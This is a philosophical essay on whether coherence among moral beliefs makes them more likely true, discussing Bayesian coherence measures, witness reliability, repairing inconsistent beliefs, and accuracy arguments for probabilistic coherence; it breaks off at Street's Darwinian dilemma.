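On the new measure, unrelated claims score 1, and claims that fit together score more. Suppose two witnesses say that Mr A and Ms B both attended a party. In the first version, A was 90% likely to go. B avoids him, so she was 90% likely to go if he stayed away but only 60% likely if he went. In the second version, A was only 10% likely to go. B likes his company, so she was 50% likely to go if he went but only 10% likely if he stayed away. The reports fit together better in the second version, but the Glass-Olsson measure scores it at 0.26 and the first at 0.55, because in the first version both guests were likely to come anyway. The new measure scores the second version at 4.2 and the first at 0.93.

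To find out whether their measure tracks the truth, Hartmann and Trpin ran a simulation that works roughly as follows:

1. The program creates up to 100 possible worlds with random probabilities, one of which is the actual world.
2. It creates between two and seven claims, each of which is true in a random selection of worlds.
3. For each claim, it creates a piece of evidence that is true in the actual world and that makes the claim more probable.
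4. It calculates how coherent the claims are, and checks whether they are all true in the actual world.

The evidence is meant to connect the claims with reality, but it can make a false claim more probable. For example, the fact that Mary lives on a farm makes it more probable that she has a lamb, even if she has a goat instead.

Hartmann and Trpin then calculated how well each measure distinguishes sets of claims that are all true from sets that contain a falsehood. Their statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen true set scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect measure gets 1. All four measures they tested beat guessing. With two to four claims, the differences between them weren't statistically significant. With larger sets, the new measure and a much more laborious one by Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann did best. But no measure came close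 to perfect, as the scale on the chart of overall averages runs only from 0.56 to 0.72.

Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is "likely to be our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is unavailable and true evidence confirms each claim. The simulations support the view that coherence is a guide under these conditions, but they don't show that it is the best one, because they compare four measures of coherence with one another and not with other kinds of guide.

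The requirement of true evidence is also demanding in ethics. Some truth must support each of a person's moral beliefs, even the false ones. If the realist could establish this, she would already have answered much of the isolation objection. The program picks its claims at random, whereas people get their moral beliefs from their upbringing, their temperament and one another, so coherence could be a better sign of truth in the program's claims than in an ideology.

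*Coherence And Reflective Luck* describes simulated agents who can ignore evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent. Ignoring it protected them from random misinformation, which made their beliefs more stable in noisy environments. This stability is useful if someone's beliefs are mostly right, but ignoring evidence can also preserve wrong beliefs, as when Caligula dismissed his pity for a prisoner as a moment of weakness.

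### Ranking only some sets

Bovens and Hartmann responded to their own theorem by giving up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. Hartmann and Trpin (2024), in *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence*, illustrate why this is plausible. One group of witnesses says that the culprit was a woman, had a Danish accent and drove a Ford. Another says that the culprit wore Coco Chanel shoes, had a French accent and drove a Ford. The shoes go with the French accent, but the Ford doesn't, and there may be no answer as to which description is more coherent.

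Bovens and Hartmann's replacement is a score that depends on the quality of the witnesses. It divides the posterior probability of the claims by the highest posterior that claims with the same joint prior could have, which they would have if they were all true or all false together. In the notation of their theorem, where a low *x* means good witnesses, the score is

$$\frac{a_0+(1-a_0)x^n}{a_0+a_1x+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

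One set is more coherent than another only if it scores higher for *every* value of *x*. If the order depends on *x*, the two sets can't be ranked. This is true of the clustered and scattered reports about the body in Tokyo, but the clustered reports become more coherent when the witnesses agree a little more closely. Bovens and Hartmann compare this with a standard way of ranking income distributions by inequality, which also leaves some pairs unranked.

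This approach leaves too many pairs unranked. Learning that Tweety, the flightless bird, is a penguin clearly makes the story more coherent. But if eight of every ten flightless pet birds are penguins and two are emus, the longer story scores higher only when *x* is below about 0.7, so Bovens and Hartmann's rule doesn't rank the two stories. The philosopher Wouter Meijs found that even a one-in-a-million chance of a pet ostrich can prevent a ranking, although the order then changes only for witnesses whose reports are almost worthless. Bovens and Hartmann admit that their rule sometimes fails to rank sets that we can rank intuitively, but think it can be saved. Hartmann and Trpin's 2024 measure instead compares the posterior with what it would be if the claims were unrelated, and the possible ostrich doesn't change its ranking.

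For sets with the same joint prior, Bovens and Hartmann's rule guarantees that the more coherent set is more probable. This is because, under the rule, one set is more coherent than another only if it is more probable however reliable the witnesses are. A realist can use the rule without knowing how reliable people's moral intuitions are, provided they are equally reliable. But she can't use an outlook's greater coherence to infer that it is more probable, because she has to compare the probabilities to find out which outlook is more coherent.

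### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Olsson and Stefan Schubert looked for a link between coherence and the reliability of sources, rather than truth. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), they call a measure of coherence *reliability-conducive* if more coherence implies a higher probability that the sources are reliable. They found that Shogenji's measure and several measures of mutual support pass this test in the most basic case.

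The result is easy to derive for two witnesses in Olsson's model, where each has a probability *r* of being reliable. If both are reliable, they make their two claims only if both claims are true, which has probability *P*(*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂). If at least one is guessing, the probability of getting the two reports is *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂), because an unreliable witness makes a claim as often as it would be true anyway. The first figure divided by the second is exactly Shogenji's measure, so by Bayes's theorem

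$$P(\text{both reliable}\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{r^2C_S}{r^2C_S+1-r^2}$$

The probability that both witnesses are reliable, given that they agree, always rises with *C*ₛ. The agreement that Smith did it had a Shogenji score of 10, and the agreement that the culprit is a woman had a score of 2. If *r* is 0.2, the agreement about Smith raises the probability that both witnesses are reliable from 4% to 29%, while the agreement about a woman raises it to only 8%. If *r* is 0.5, the probability rises from 25% to 77% and 40% respectively. So the agreement about Smith is always the better sign of reliability, although it isn't always more likely to be true.

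This could matter in ethics, because people who have proved reliable on one question may deserve more trust on others. If two strangers independently reach the same unusual view about inheritance, we have some reason to take their views on punishment more seriously.

Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence is reliability-conducive in general, and an example with three witnesses shows why. Suppose each names ten squares on the map of Tokyo. In one group, all three witnesses share two squares, and each pair shares three more. In the other group, all three share one square, and no other square is named twice. If *r*, the prior probability that each witness is reliable, is 0.2, all three are more likely to be reliable in the group with more overlap (10% against 7%). If *r* is 0.8, they are less likely to be (83% against 91%). When the witnesses are probably reliable, the main alternative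 to all three being reliable is that just one is guessing, and a large overlap between the other two makes this alternative more likely. So whichever group a measure ranks higher, the ranking will be wrong for some values of *r*.

### Roche's proof

The impossibility theorems compare more coherent beliefs with less coherent ones. In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche asks a simpler question: if all we know about someone is that she holds a certain belief, should learning that her beliefs as a whole are coherent make us more confident that this one is true?

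Roche argues that learning that a person's beliefs are coherent should make us more confident that a particular one of them is true. If all her beliefs are true, then so is this one, so learning that this one is true would make it more likely that they all are. Beliefs that are all true are consistent, and only consistent beliefs can be coherent. He concludes that the truth of this one belief makes it more likely that her beliefs are coherent. If one claim makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely, so the coherence of her beliefs must make it more likely that this one is true.

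Support doesn't always pass along a chain. If someone draws a card and says it is a heart, that makes it more likely that the card is red, and its being red would make it more likely to be a diamond. But the person's report makes a diamond less likely. Roche therefore relies on a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for support to pass along the chain. To apply it, he has to assume, among other things, that even if some of her beliefs are false, she is no less likely to be consistent if this one is true than if it is false. This seems right to him.

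Roche's conclusion wouldn't be right for Caligula. Nearly all his moral beliefs are false, so one of his rare true ones is more likely to conflict with the rest than a false one is. Roche could reply that his conclusion is about someone we know nothing else about, and he accepts that further information can reverse it. But a realist usually knows a good deal about the people whose moral outlooks she judges, including what else they believe and how they were brought up.

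Roche says coherentists should take little comfort from his proof. The increase in probability may be small, and may leave a belief more likely false than true. In an example he uses to show that his assumptions are compatible, learning that the person's beliefs are coherent raises a belief's probability from 0.28 to 0.5, but learning only that they are consistent raises it by the same amount. He thinks the argument also works for the property of having consistent beliefs *whose number is prime*, which nobody would consider a source of justification.

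### Changing what stays equal

Other philosophers argue that the theorems don't refute the original rule. Huemer points out in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the objection assumes coherentists must hold that coherence always adds justification. But that claim is qualified by "other things being equal", and a coherentist can dispute which other things must be equal.

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest keeping the probability of each individual claim equal, instead of the probability that all the claims are true. This seems reasonable, because coherence is supposed to be about how the individual claims combine. It also rules out comparing the clustered and scattered reports, since the clustered witnesses name about 28 squares each on average and the scattered ones about 42.

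For two claims the suggestion works perfectly. If *s* is the sum of their individual probabilities, their posterior is

$$P^*=\frac{a_0}{a_0(1-x)^2+sx+(1-s)x^2}$$

With *s* fixed, this rises with *a*₀ for every value of *x*. The Shogenji and Glass-Olsson scores also rise with *a*₀, so the more coherent pair is always more probable.

Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample for larger sets, but had no proof that there couldn't be one. The map of Tokyo provides one. Suppose that three witnesses name 30 squares each, in either of two patterns:

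| | Bunched | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that all three name | 6 | 5 |
| Squares that exactly two name | 30 | 6 |
| Squares that only one names | 12 | 63 |
| Squares that nobody names | 52 | 26 |
| Shogenji score | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Glass-Olsson score | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Posterior with good witnesses (*x* = 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Posterior with poor witnesses (*x* = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The bunched reports are more coherent on both measures, and they also look more coherent. But if the witnesses are good, the bunched reports are less likely to all be true, because there are many squares where just one witness would be wrong. Meijs and Douven anticipated that they might have to hold something else equal if such a case turned up.

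Schupbach does so. Besides the reliability of the witnesses, he fixes the product of the claims' individual probabilities, which Shogenji calls their *total individual strength*, and the probability of receiving all the reports. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is

$$P^*=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\times p^n}{P(E_1\wedge\dots\wedge E_n)}$$

where *p* is the probability that a witness reports a true claim. Everything here is now fixed except the joint prior. Shogenji's score is the joint prior divided by the total individual strength, which is also fixed. So the score and the posterior must rise and fall together, and more coherence always means a higher probability.

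Olsson replies to proposals of this kind that if we hold enough fixed, the link becomes true by definition. His rule is that we may fix only what can vary without affecting coherence, and fixing total individual strength breaks this rule because total individual strength is part of Shogenji's formula. Schupbach answers in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions* (2015) that the rule is too strict. Someone who studies whether diet affects lung cancer has to compare smokers with smokers, even though smoking affects what people eat.

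Schupbach is right about smoking, but his conditions allow very few comparisons. He shows that they do let coherence vary, contrary to Schubert's objection. He starts with two unrelated claims that each have a probability of 50%, so the probability that both are true is 25%, and lowers that joint probability to 17%. To meet all his conditions, the probability of one claim then has to rise to about 87% and that of the other has to fall to about 29%. If each claim kept its own probability, the pair's coherence couldn't change under these conditions. It is hard to imagine two real moral outlooks that differ in such a precisely balanced way.

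Meijs and Douven also make a proposal that avoids this problem. People often find it easier to judge how well claims fit together than how probable they are, so their judgments of coherence may influence the probabilities they assign. We could then ask whether the combinations of claims that someone considers more probable *because* they cohere are true more often than other combinations. Meijs and Douven don't think anyone can answer this without empirical research, and they leave open whether the answer is yes for any person or subject. This question is more useful to a realist than whether some coherence measure satisfies a set of conditions, but it is hard to answer in ethics because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check the combinations against.

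### Coherent evidence and coherent conclusions

Gregory Wheeler and Richard Scheines argue that whether coherent evidence gives a hypothesis more support depends on what causes what. Each of the earlier witnesses would accuse Smith with probability 0.6 if he were guilty and 0.3 if he were innocent. With a prior of 0.1, two independent accusations raise the probability of his guilt to 0.31, but only to 0.18 if one witness copied the other. The independent accusations (the events of their accusing him, not what they say) have a Shogenji coherence score of only 1.07, while the copied ones, which always occur together, score 3.0. Because one copied accusation causes the other, the pair is more coherent but provides weaker evidence of guilt.

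Lydia McGrew argues that we usually want to know how strongly witnesses' reports support a particular hypothesis, so it is a mistake to concentrate on whether everything they say is true. If one witness says that Smith robbed the bank and left on foot, and another says that Smith robbed it and left by car, they can't both be completely right. Their statements are as incoherent as possible on the usual measures, but together they may still be good evidence that Smith robbed the bank.

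People often reach the same moral conclusion from conflicting theories. One person may oppose slavery because it causes misery, and another because it violates rights that have nothing to do with misery. If they reached their conclusions independently, their agreement may be better evidence that slavery is wrong than the agreement of two people who learned the same coherent theory from the same teacher. A realist who wants to know whether slavery is wrong therefore shouldn't simply look for the most coherent theory that condemns it.

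### Three claims about coherence and truth

A realist who says coherence makes moral beliefs more likely to be true could mean that a more coherent outlook is *always* more probable, other things being equal. She can defend this for pairs of claims, but for larger sets so much must be equal that the rule hardly ever applies to real people's beliefs.

She could instead mean that a more coherent outlook is *usually* more probable. The simulations support this for computer-generated claims. To extend it to ethics, she needs reason to think that actual moral outlooks resemble those claims in the relevant ways, and in particular that false moral beliefs don't tend to come in coherent groups.

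Or she could mean that coherence raises the probability of moral beliefs under certain conditions, for instance when several people independently have the same intuition and each is more likely to have it if it is true. This follows from the rules of probability, and the theorems don't contradict it. But she can't use it to draw conclusions about a particular moral belief until she has shown that the conditions hold.

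## Does removing inconsistencies remove errors?

A moral realist who can't show that mutual support is a sign of truth might make the weaker suggestion that people get closer to the truth when they remove contradictions from their moral views, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

An inconsistent set of moral beliefs contains at least one falsehood, whatever the moral facts are and however people formed their beliefs, so this conclusion doesn't require moral intuitions to be reliable or independent. But a consistent set may contain no truths at all, just as a shop's accounts can balance even if the owner invented every figure. Changing a belief just to restore consistency could easily make the set less accurate, as could changing an entry in the accounts just to make the totals agree.

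### Three beliefs about animals

Consider a woman who believes all of the following:

1. Serious animal suffering outweighs minor human pleasure.
2. Factory farming causes serious animal suffering for the sake of minor human pleasure.
3. It is permissible to buy the products of factory farms.

These beliefs are in tension, but they aren't strictly inconsistent, because she might think that shoppers aren't responsible for what farmers do. Suppose she is also certain that it is wrong to buy the products of any practice that causes suffering for the sake of pleasure when the suffering outweighs the pleasure. Suppose too that she is right about this. Then at least one of her three beliefs must be false.

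She can restore consistency by reversing any one of these beliefs. She might decide that animals matter so little that their suffering doesn't outweigh even a minor human pleasure. She might decide that the animals don't suffer seriously, that cheap meat gives people more than a minor pleasure because it keeps them well fed, or that it is wrong to buy the meat. Any of these changes would make her beliefs consistent, so she can't use logic alone to choose among them.

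If exactly one of the three beliefs is false and she reverses one at random, she has a 1/3 chance of picking the false one and ending up with no errors. But she has a 2/3 chance of reversing a true belief, which leaves her with two errors. The expected number of errors therefore rises from 1 to

$$\tfrac13\times 0+\tfrac23\times 2=\tfrac43.$$

The result is worse with larger sets. If ten beliefs can't all be true and exactly one is false, reversing one of the ten at random raises the expected number of errors from 1 to 1.8. A random reversal lowers the expected number only if more than half of the beliefs are false.

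She could be more cautious and stop believing one of the three, without believing its opposite. If she picks it at random, the expected number of errors falls from 1 to 2/3, but only because she has fewer beliefs. On average, a third of the two she keeps are still false.

### What a repair needs

To do better, she needs some ability to tell which belief is false. Suppose again that exactly one is false, and that she identifies it with probability *q*. If she drops the belief she suspects, the expected share of errors among the remaining two is (1 − *q*)/2, which is an improvement if *q* is above 1/3. If she reverses it, the expected number of errors is 2(1 − *q*), which is an improvement only if *q* is above 1/2. So if *q* is between 1/3 and 1/2, she is better than chance at finding the false belief, but reversing the one she suspects makes her moral views less accurate on average.

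In practice she doesn't know that exactly one belief is false, but she may trust some of them more than others. Suppose that before she noticed the conflict she gave the three beliefs probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and treated them as unrelated. Once she learns that they can't all be true, the probability that the third is false rises from 40% to 70%:

$$\frac{0.4}{1-0.9\times0.8\times0.6}\approx 0.70$$

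If these probabilities are reasonable, she should reverse the third belief and stop buying the meat, which lowers the expected number of errors from 1.23 to 0.82. But if she had given all three beliefs a probability of 80%, each would still be 59% likely to be true after she noticed the conflict. Reversing any one of them would then raise the expected number of errors from 1.23 to 1.41. In that case she should become less sure of all three, but she has no good reason to believe the opposite of any of them.

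The benefit of the repair therefore depends on whether she is more confident of the beliefs that are more likely to be true. Caligula was least confident of his occasional sense that he should let a prisoner go, so he dismissed it and lost a true belief. Most people have a milder version of this problem. Someone who loves bacon may find it easy to doubt that pigs suffer, but that doubt is not evidence about whether they do.

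### A reason to look again

Olsson doesn't think coherence is truth-conducive, but he does think incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Huemer's (2006) review of Olsson's 2005 book *Against Coherence* connects this to Olsson's view that people can't doubt their beliefs at will. Olsson holds that only three things can make them doubt: surprising new evidence, a rival theory that explains something theirs does not, and the discovery that some of their own beliefs support a rival theory. The third applies to the woman, because her first two beliefs support the view that she shouldn't buy the meat.

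Huemer doubts that the list is complete, and suspects that it rests mainly on the fact that Olsson couldn't think of anything else. But the realist only needs the third item to be a good ground for doubt, and it surely is.

Reconsidering a belief is different from reversing it. The woman's second belief is partly about how farmed animals live and what they feel, so she can read what vets have found about hens in cages. She can also ask whether she would still think the meat permissible if she had never liked the taste. The contradiction gave her a reason to look for evidence on both points, though it provided none itself. If she finds some, she may improve her beliefs much more than she could have from the contradiction alone.

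Roche's argument about coherence also implies that, if we know little else about a person, learning that her beliefs are inconsistent should make us less confident of any one of them. In his numerical example, a belief's probability falls from 28% to about 20%.

A person doesn't necessarily make one of her moral beliefs more likely to be true by revising the others to fit it. If her beliefs are consistent without any revision, that is some evidence that she has been getting things right. But if she has revised them until they fit, we would expect them to be consistent whether or not they are true. Similarly, agreement among a pupil's measurements is weaker evidence that they are accurate if he altered the ones that disagreed.

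### When inconsistency seems reasonable

Even suspending judgment is sometimes a poor response to a contradiction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives an argument that it is better than believing two claims that can't both be true. Suppose a true belief scores *R*, a false one scores −*W*, and suspending judgment scores 0, with *W* greater than *R*. Someone who believes both claims scores *R* − *W* if one is true and −2*W* if neither is. Both totals are below zero, so she would have done better to suspend judgment on both claims either way.

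Daoust (2020) argues that this type of argument supports avoiding inconsistency, but not necessarily being consistent. A person who suspends judgment on all three claims about animals avoids inconsistency only because she no longer has a view on them.

The argument also weakens as the number of beliefs grows. If *R* is 1 and *W* is 1.5, two contradictory beliefs score −0.5 at best. But the three beliefs about animals score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if only one is false, which is better than suspending judgment on all of them. No other combination of belief, disbelief and suspended judgment would do better in every case. The woman may have good reasons to change her mind, but she can't be certain that any particular change will improve her score.

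The philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. But she knows that she is fallible and that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that there is probably an error somewhere, and she believes this too. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable.

If the book makes 300 independent moral claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Her belief that the book contains an error is therefore 95% likely to be true. Giving up that belief would restore consistency, but she would lose a belief that is very probably true and become complacent. Reversing one of the 300 claims instead would almost certainly add an error. Telling her that at least one claim is false doesn't show her which one, and it lowers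 the probability of each claim only from 99% to 98.9%. When the woman with three equally probable beliefs about animals learned that at least one of them was false, the probability of each fell from 80% to 59%.

So a contradiction among three beliefs is a much better reason to reconsider them than one spread across several hundred. Most people's moral outlooks probably contain both kinds. A realist should expect to be in the author's position, since she thinks there are moral facts she could get wrong.

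The author still can't use all 301 beliefs as premises at once, because together they are inconsistent, and any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that consistency matters for particular kinds of reasoning, but that drawing on inconsistent beliefs is generally better than forcing the whole system to be consistent. Field, in *Embracing Incoherence*, argues that rationality sometimes even requires incoherence, although she means a conflict between what someone believes and what they think they ought to believe.

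There may also be a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Accuracy and Coherence* considers the possibility that, past a certain point, changes that make people's judgments more accurate also tend to make them less coherent. Some psychologists think that people do well with simple rules, each suited to a different kind of problem, even though the rules can give conflicting answers. It is unclear whether moral judgment works this way, but if it does, a person who replaced all her rules with a single consistent one might make more mistakes.

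### Degrees of belief

One response to the preface paradox is that the author should have degrees of belief instead of simply believing or disbelieving each claim. If she is 99% confident of each claim and 95% confident that at least one is false, her degrees of belief follow the laws of probability, so she doesn't need to revise them. This probabilistic coherence is weaker than the kind that requires beliefs to support one another, but it gives the realist a stronger connection between coherence and accuracy.

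Joyce (2009) traces early defences of probabilistic coherence to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who argued that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are disposed to make self-defeating choices. For example, someone who is 60% confident of a claim and 60% confident of its negation may pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. She would then lose 20 cents whether the claim is true or false.

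This shows that incoherence can be expensive, but a realist wants to know whether it makes people less accurate. The philosopher James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, set out to show that it does. Richard Pettigrew developed the approach in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, where he measures inaccuracy by squared error. We take the difference between a person's degree of belief in each claim and the claim's truth value (1 if it is true and 0 if it is false), square it, and add up the results:

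$$S=\sum_i (c_i-w_i)^2$$

Here *cᵢ* is the degree of belief in claim *i*, and *wᵢ* is that claim's truth value. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for a few ways of dividing confidence between a claim and its negation.

| Confidence in the claim and in its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
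| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The first pair is incoherent, because the two figures add up to more than 1. The second is coherent, and it scores better whether the claim is true or false. In the jargon, the second pair *accuracy-dominates* the first. The argument for probabilistic coherence generalises this example:

1. Degrees of belief are better, as far as knowledge is concerned, exactly to the extent that they are more accurate.
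2. Squared error, or a measure that shares certain properties with it, is the right measure of inaccuracy.
3. It is irrational to have degrees of belief if some alternative is more accurate whatever the truth is.
4. For any incoherent degrees of belief, there is a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is. Nothing dominates coherent degrees of belief in this way.
5. Therefore rational degrees of belief are coherent.

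The fourth step is a theorem, which geometry can explain for a claim and its negation. The degrees of belief in the two are the coordinates of a point in a square. The perfectly accurate point is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent points are on the straight line between these corners, and the score is the squared distance from a point to the correct corner. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets the line at a point that is closer to *both* corners, by Pythagoras's theorem. For (0.6, 0.6), that point is (0.5, 0.5), and the score improves by the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.02. A point already on the line can only get closer to one corner by moving away from the other.

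The second premise is the most technical and perhaps the easiest to attack. Joyce's original argument used six axioms about how to measure distance from the truth. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objects that two of them are implausible and that the argument fails without them. The choice of measure matters. Suppose we add up the plain differences instead of their squares. Confidence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation is then a distance of exactly 1 from the truth, whether the claim is true or false, and so is confidence of 0.5 in both. No coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases.

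However, plain differences are a strange way to measure accuracy. Someone who is justifiably 60% confident of a claim would expect to improve her score by becoming certain of it. With squared error, she would expect her best score from staying at 60%. Measures on which people with coherent degrees of confidence always expect their own to score best are called *strictly proper*. The theorem holds for every strictly proper measure that is continuous and adds up the scores for individual claims.

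### Becoming less incoherent

Nobody's degrees of belief are fully coherent, because that would require being certain of every logical truth, however complicated, and noticing every logical connection between one's opinions. An argument that only classed incoherent people as irrational would be of little use to them.

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) therefore looked at people who become less incoherent without becoming fully coherent. They measured a person's incoherence by the distance from her degrees of belief to the nearest coherent ones. With squared error, this is the squared length of the perpendicular in the example. They proved that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent point, even part of the way. Someone who goes from believing both a claim and its negation to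 degree 0.6 to believing both to degree 0.55 is still incoherent, but her squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether the claim is true or false.

Other ways of becoming less incoherent have no such guarantee. If she goes to 0.95 and 0.10 instead, her incoherence falls from 0.02 to about 0.001, but if the claim is false, her score worsens from 0.52 to 1.71. The most she can be certain of gaining by becoming coherent has fallen to about 0.001, which is a rather weak sense in which her situation has improved.

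Even becoming fully coherent is certain to improve her accuracy only if she adopts the right probabilities. If she starts out 60% confident in both the claim and its negation, a coherent pair of probabilities makes her more accurate whether the claim is true or false only if it gives the claim a probability between about 49% and 51%. But a person who notices that her confidence adds up to 120% is quite likely to decide that she was right to be 60% confident in the claim, and lower her confidence in its negation to 40%. If the claim is false, this makes her less accurate.

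### What a realist gains

The accuracy argument works only if moral claims are true or false, which realists already accept. Moral facts don't have to cause anything, and moral intuitions don't have to be independent or even slightly reliable. A non-naturalist who doesn't know how her moral beliefs are connected to the moral facts can still make those beliefs more accurate by moving towards the nearest coherent alternative. The isolation objection doesn't affect this result, because the improvement is guaranteed in the same way that an inconsistent set is guaranteed to contain a falsehood.

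This certainty is relative to the possibilities that logic leaves open. Many realists think that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. If so, and if cruelty is wrong, then it is wrong in every possible world. Complete confidence that it is wrong is then the most accurate attitude in all of them. But someone who doesn't already know whether cruelty is wrong can't use this to improve her beliefs, because she has to allow for cases that may turn out to be impossible.

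The woman with the beliefs about animals shows how much remains open. Suppose she is 80% confident of each of her three beliefs and certain of the premise that makes them inconsistent. Since at most two can be true, coherent degrees of belief in them can't add up to more than 2, and hers add up to 2.4. To become coherent with the least change, she would lower her confidence in each to about 67%. The table compares these adjusted degrees of belief with those of two more opinionated people, one who is strongly against buying the meat and one who thinks animals hardly matter, in the cases where exactly one belief is false.

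| Confidence in beliefs 1, 2 and 3 | Score if only 1 is false | Score if only 2 is false | Score if only 3 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearest coherent: 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Against buying: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| Animals hardly matter: 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The woman is sure to make a small improvement if she spreads her doubt over all three beliefs, lowering her confidence in each to 67%. She is also sure to improve if she lowers it to 59%, the figure she got by treating the conflict as evidence. Compared with 67%, this is slightly less accurate if only one belief is false and more accurate if two or three are. Coherence gives her no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

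Coherence doesn't help in choosing between the two opinionated people, since both are coherent. At least one of them is badly wrong, and would have been more accurate with the woman's original, incoherent opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes the requirement of probabilistic coherence as "relatively weak and undemanding" compared with what people usually mean by proportioning belief to evidence. Caligula can satisfy it by being 99% confident that suffering is good and 1% confident that it isn't. No theorem about coherence gives him a reason to change these opinions, even though, if he is wrong, his inaccuracy score is 1.96 out of a worst possible 2.

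## Are moral intuitions credible and independent enough for coherence to count?

A realist who wants more from coherence than a small, guaranteed gain in accuracy has to treat moral intuitions as evidence. Agreement among intuitions makes them more likely to be true if people are more likely to have an intuition when it is true, and if the intuitions don't depend too heavily on one another. Philosophers have argued about the first condition for decades, usually in disputes about whether reflective equilibrium can justify anything. They have paid less attention to the second, which may be harder to meet.

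### Considered judgments and fiction

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a more coherent set of beliefs is better justified than a less coherent one only if some of the beliefs are credible for a reason other than their coherence, for instance because they report observations. In his view, the mere fact that someone holds a moral conviction firmly gives it "a status no better than fiction". He put the point less carefully in 1985, when he complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

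People can answer the charge that they are only re-shuffling their beliefs by bringing in something new. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, follows Michael DePaul in asking people to seek experiences that might offset the biases of their upbringing. A white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if it contains no philosophical argument. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point to background theories. Many gamblers think that black is due after a run of reds. This belief could fit perfectly with a bad principle about chance, but probability theory gives them a reason to abandon both. Anyone who doubts probability theory can record a few thousand spins of the wheel. The man who watches the film has no such check on his new intuitions, so Brandt can still ask why they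 are better than fiction.

Knight replies that we can't be certain moral subjectivism is false. If moral truths depend on what people believe after careful reflection, then a considered judgment is more likely to be true than a claim that nobody believes. Suppose we give a 5% probability to a view on which a person's considered judgments are always true, and otherwise treat them as guesses with a 50% chance of being right. Each judgment then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. But all of this support comes from the possibility that realism is false, so a realist can't use it. Knight also suggests that careful reflection may bring people closer to the truth if realism is correct, but doesn't give the reason Brandt asked for to think that it does.

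### Rawls's filters

Rawls proposed to start only from considered moral judgments, which have to be calm and disinterested. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, or without the ability, opportunity or desire to reach a correct decision.

Rawls's filter excludes moral judgments that people make while upset, and we would have similar doubts about a frightened witness in court. Psychologists can show that frightened witnesses misremember faces by comparing their descriptions with photographs, but nobody can compare upset people's moral judgments with the moral facts in this way. If a man who grew up approving of public floggings is horrified when he attends one, the filter would discard his horror and keep the approval he had calmly held before. Norman Daniels noted the worry that a filter of this kind takes sides on moral questions.

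Knight thinks it is a mistake to leave out hesitant judgments. He imagines a principle that fits many judgments a person holds weakly, and a rival that fits only one judgment, which she is sure of. If we count only confident judgments, the rival wins automatically. Yet nine independent intuitions that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 slightly outweigh one with a ratio of 5, since 1.2⁹ is about 5.2. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues for dropping Rawls's filters altogether, because the process of adjustment can produce reasonable commitments without them. This depends on whether the unfiltered judgments include enough good ones to correct the bad ones.

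The filters also fail to exclude many intuitions shaped by irrelevant factors. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, review experiments in which people's moral intuitions changed with the wording of a case, the order of the cases, whether someone did harm up close or from a distance, and unrelated feelings of disgust. Asking people to reflect first seems to make little difference. Critics call reflective equilibrium "garbage in, garbage out" because they conclude that these influences on the intuitions leave the resulting beliefs without justification.

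This conclusion is too strong. An influence unrelated to the truth can weaken evidence without making it worthless. Suppose people have an intuition 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the wording of the question randomly determines the answer half the time, the figures become 60% and 40%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Ten independent intuitions of that quality would still raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.87. An influence that pushed everyone the same way regardless of the truth would be much more serious.

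### Street's dilemma and Enoch's reply

Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection is an influence of this kind. Nearly everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than a stranger's, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. Street asks realists how the influence of selection is related to the moral truths they believe in, and thinks that neither answer is acceptable:

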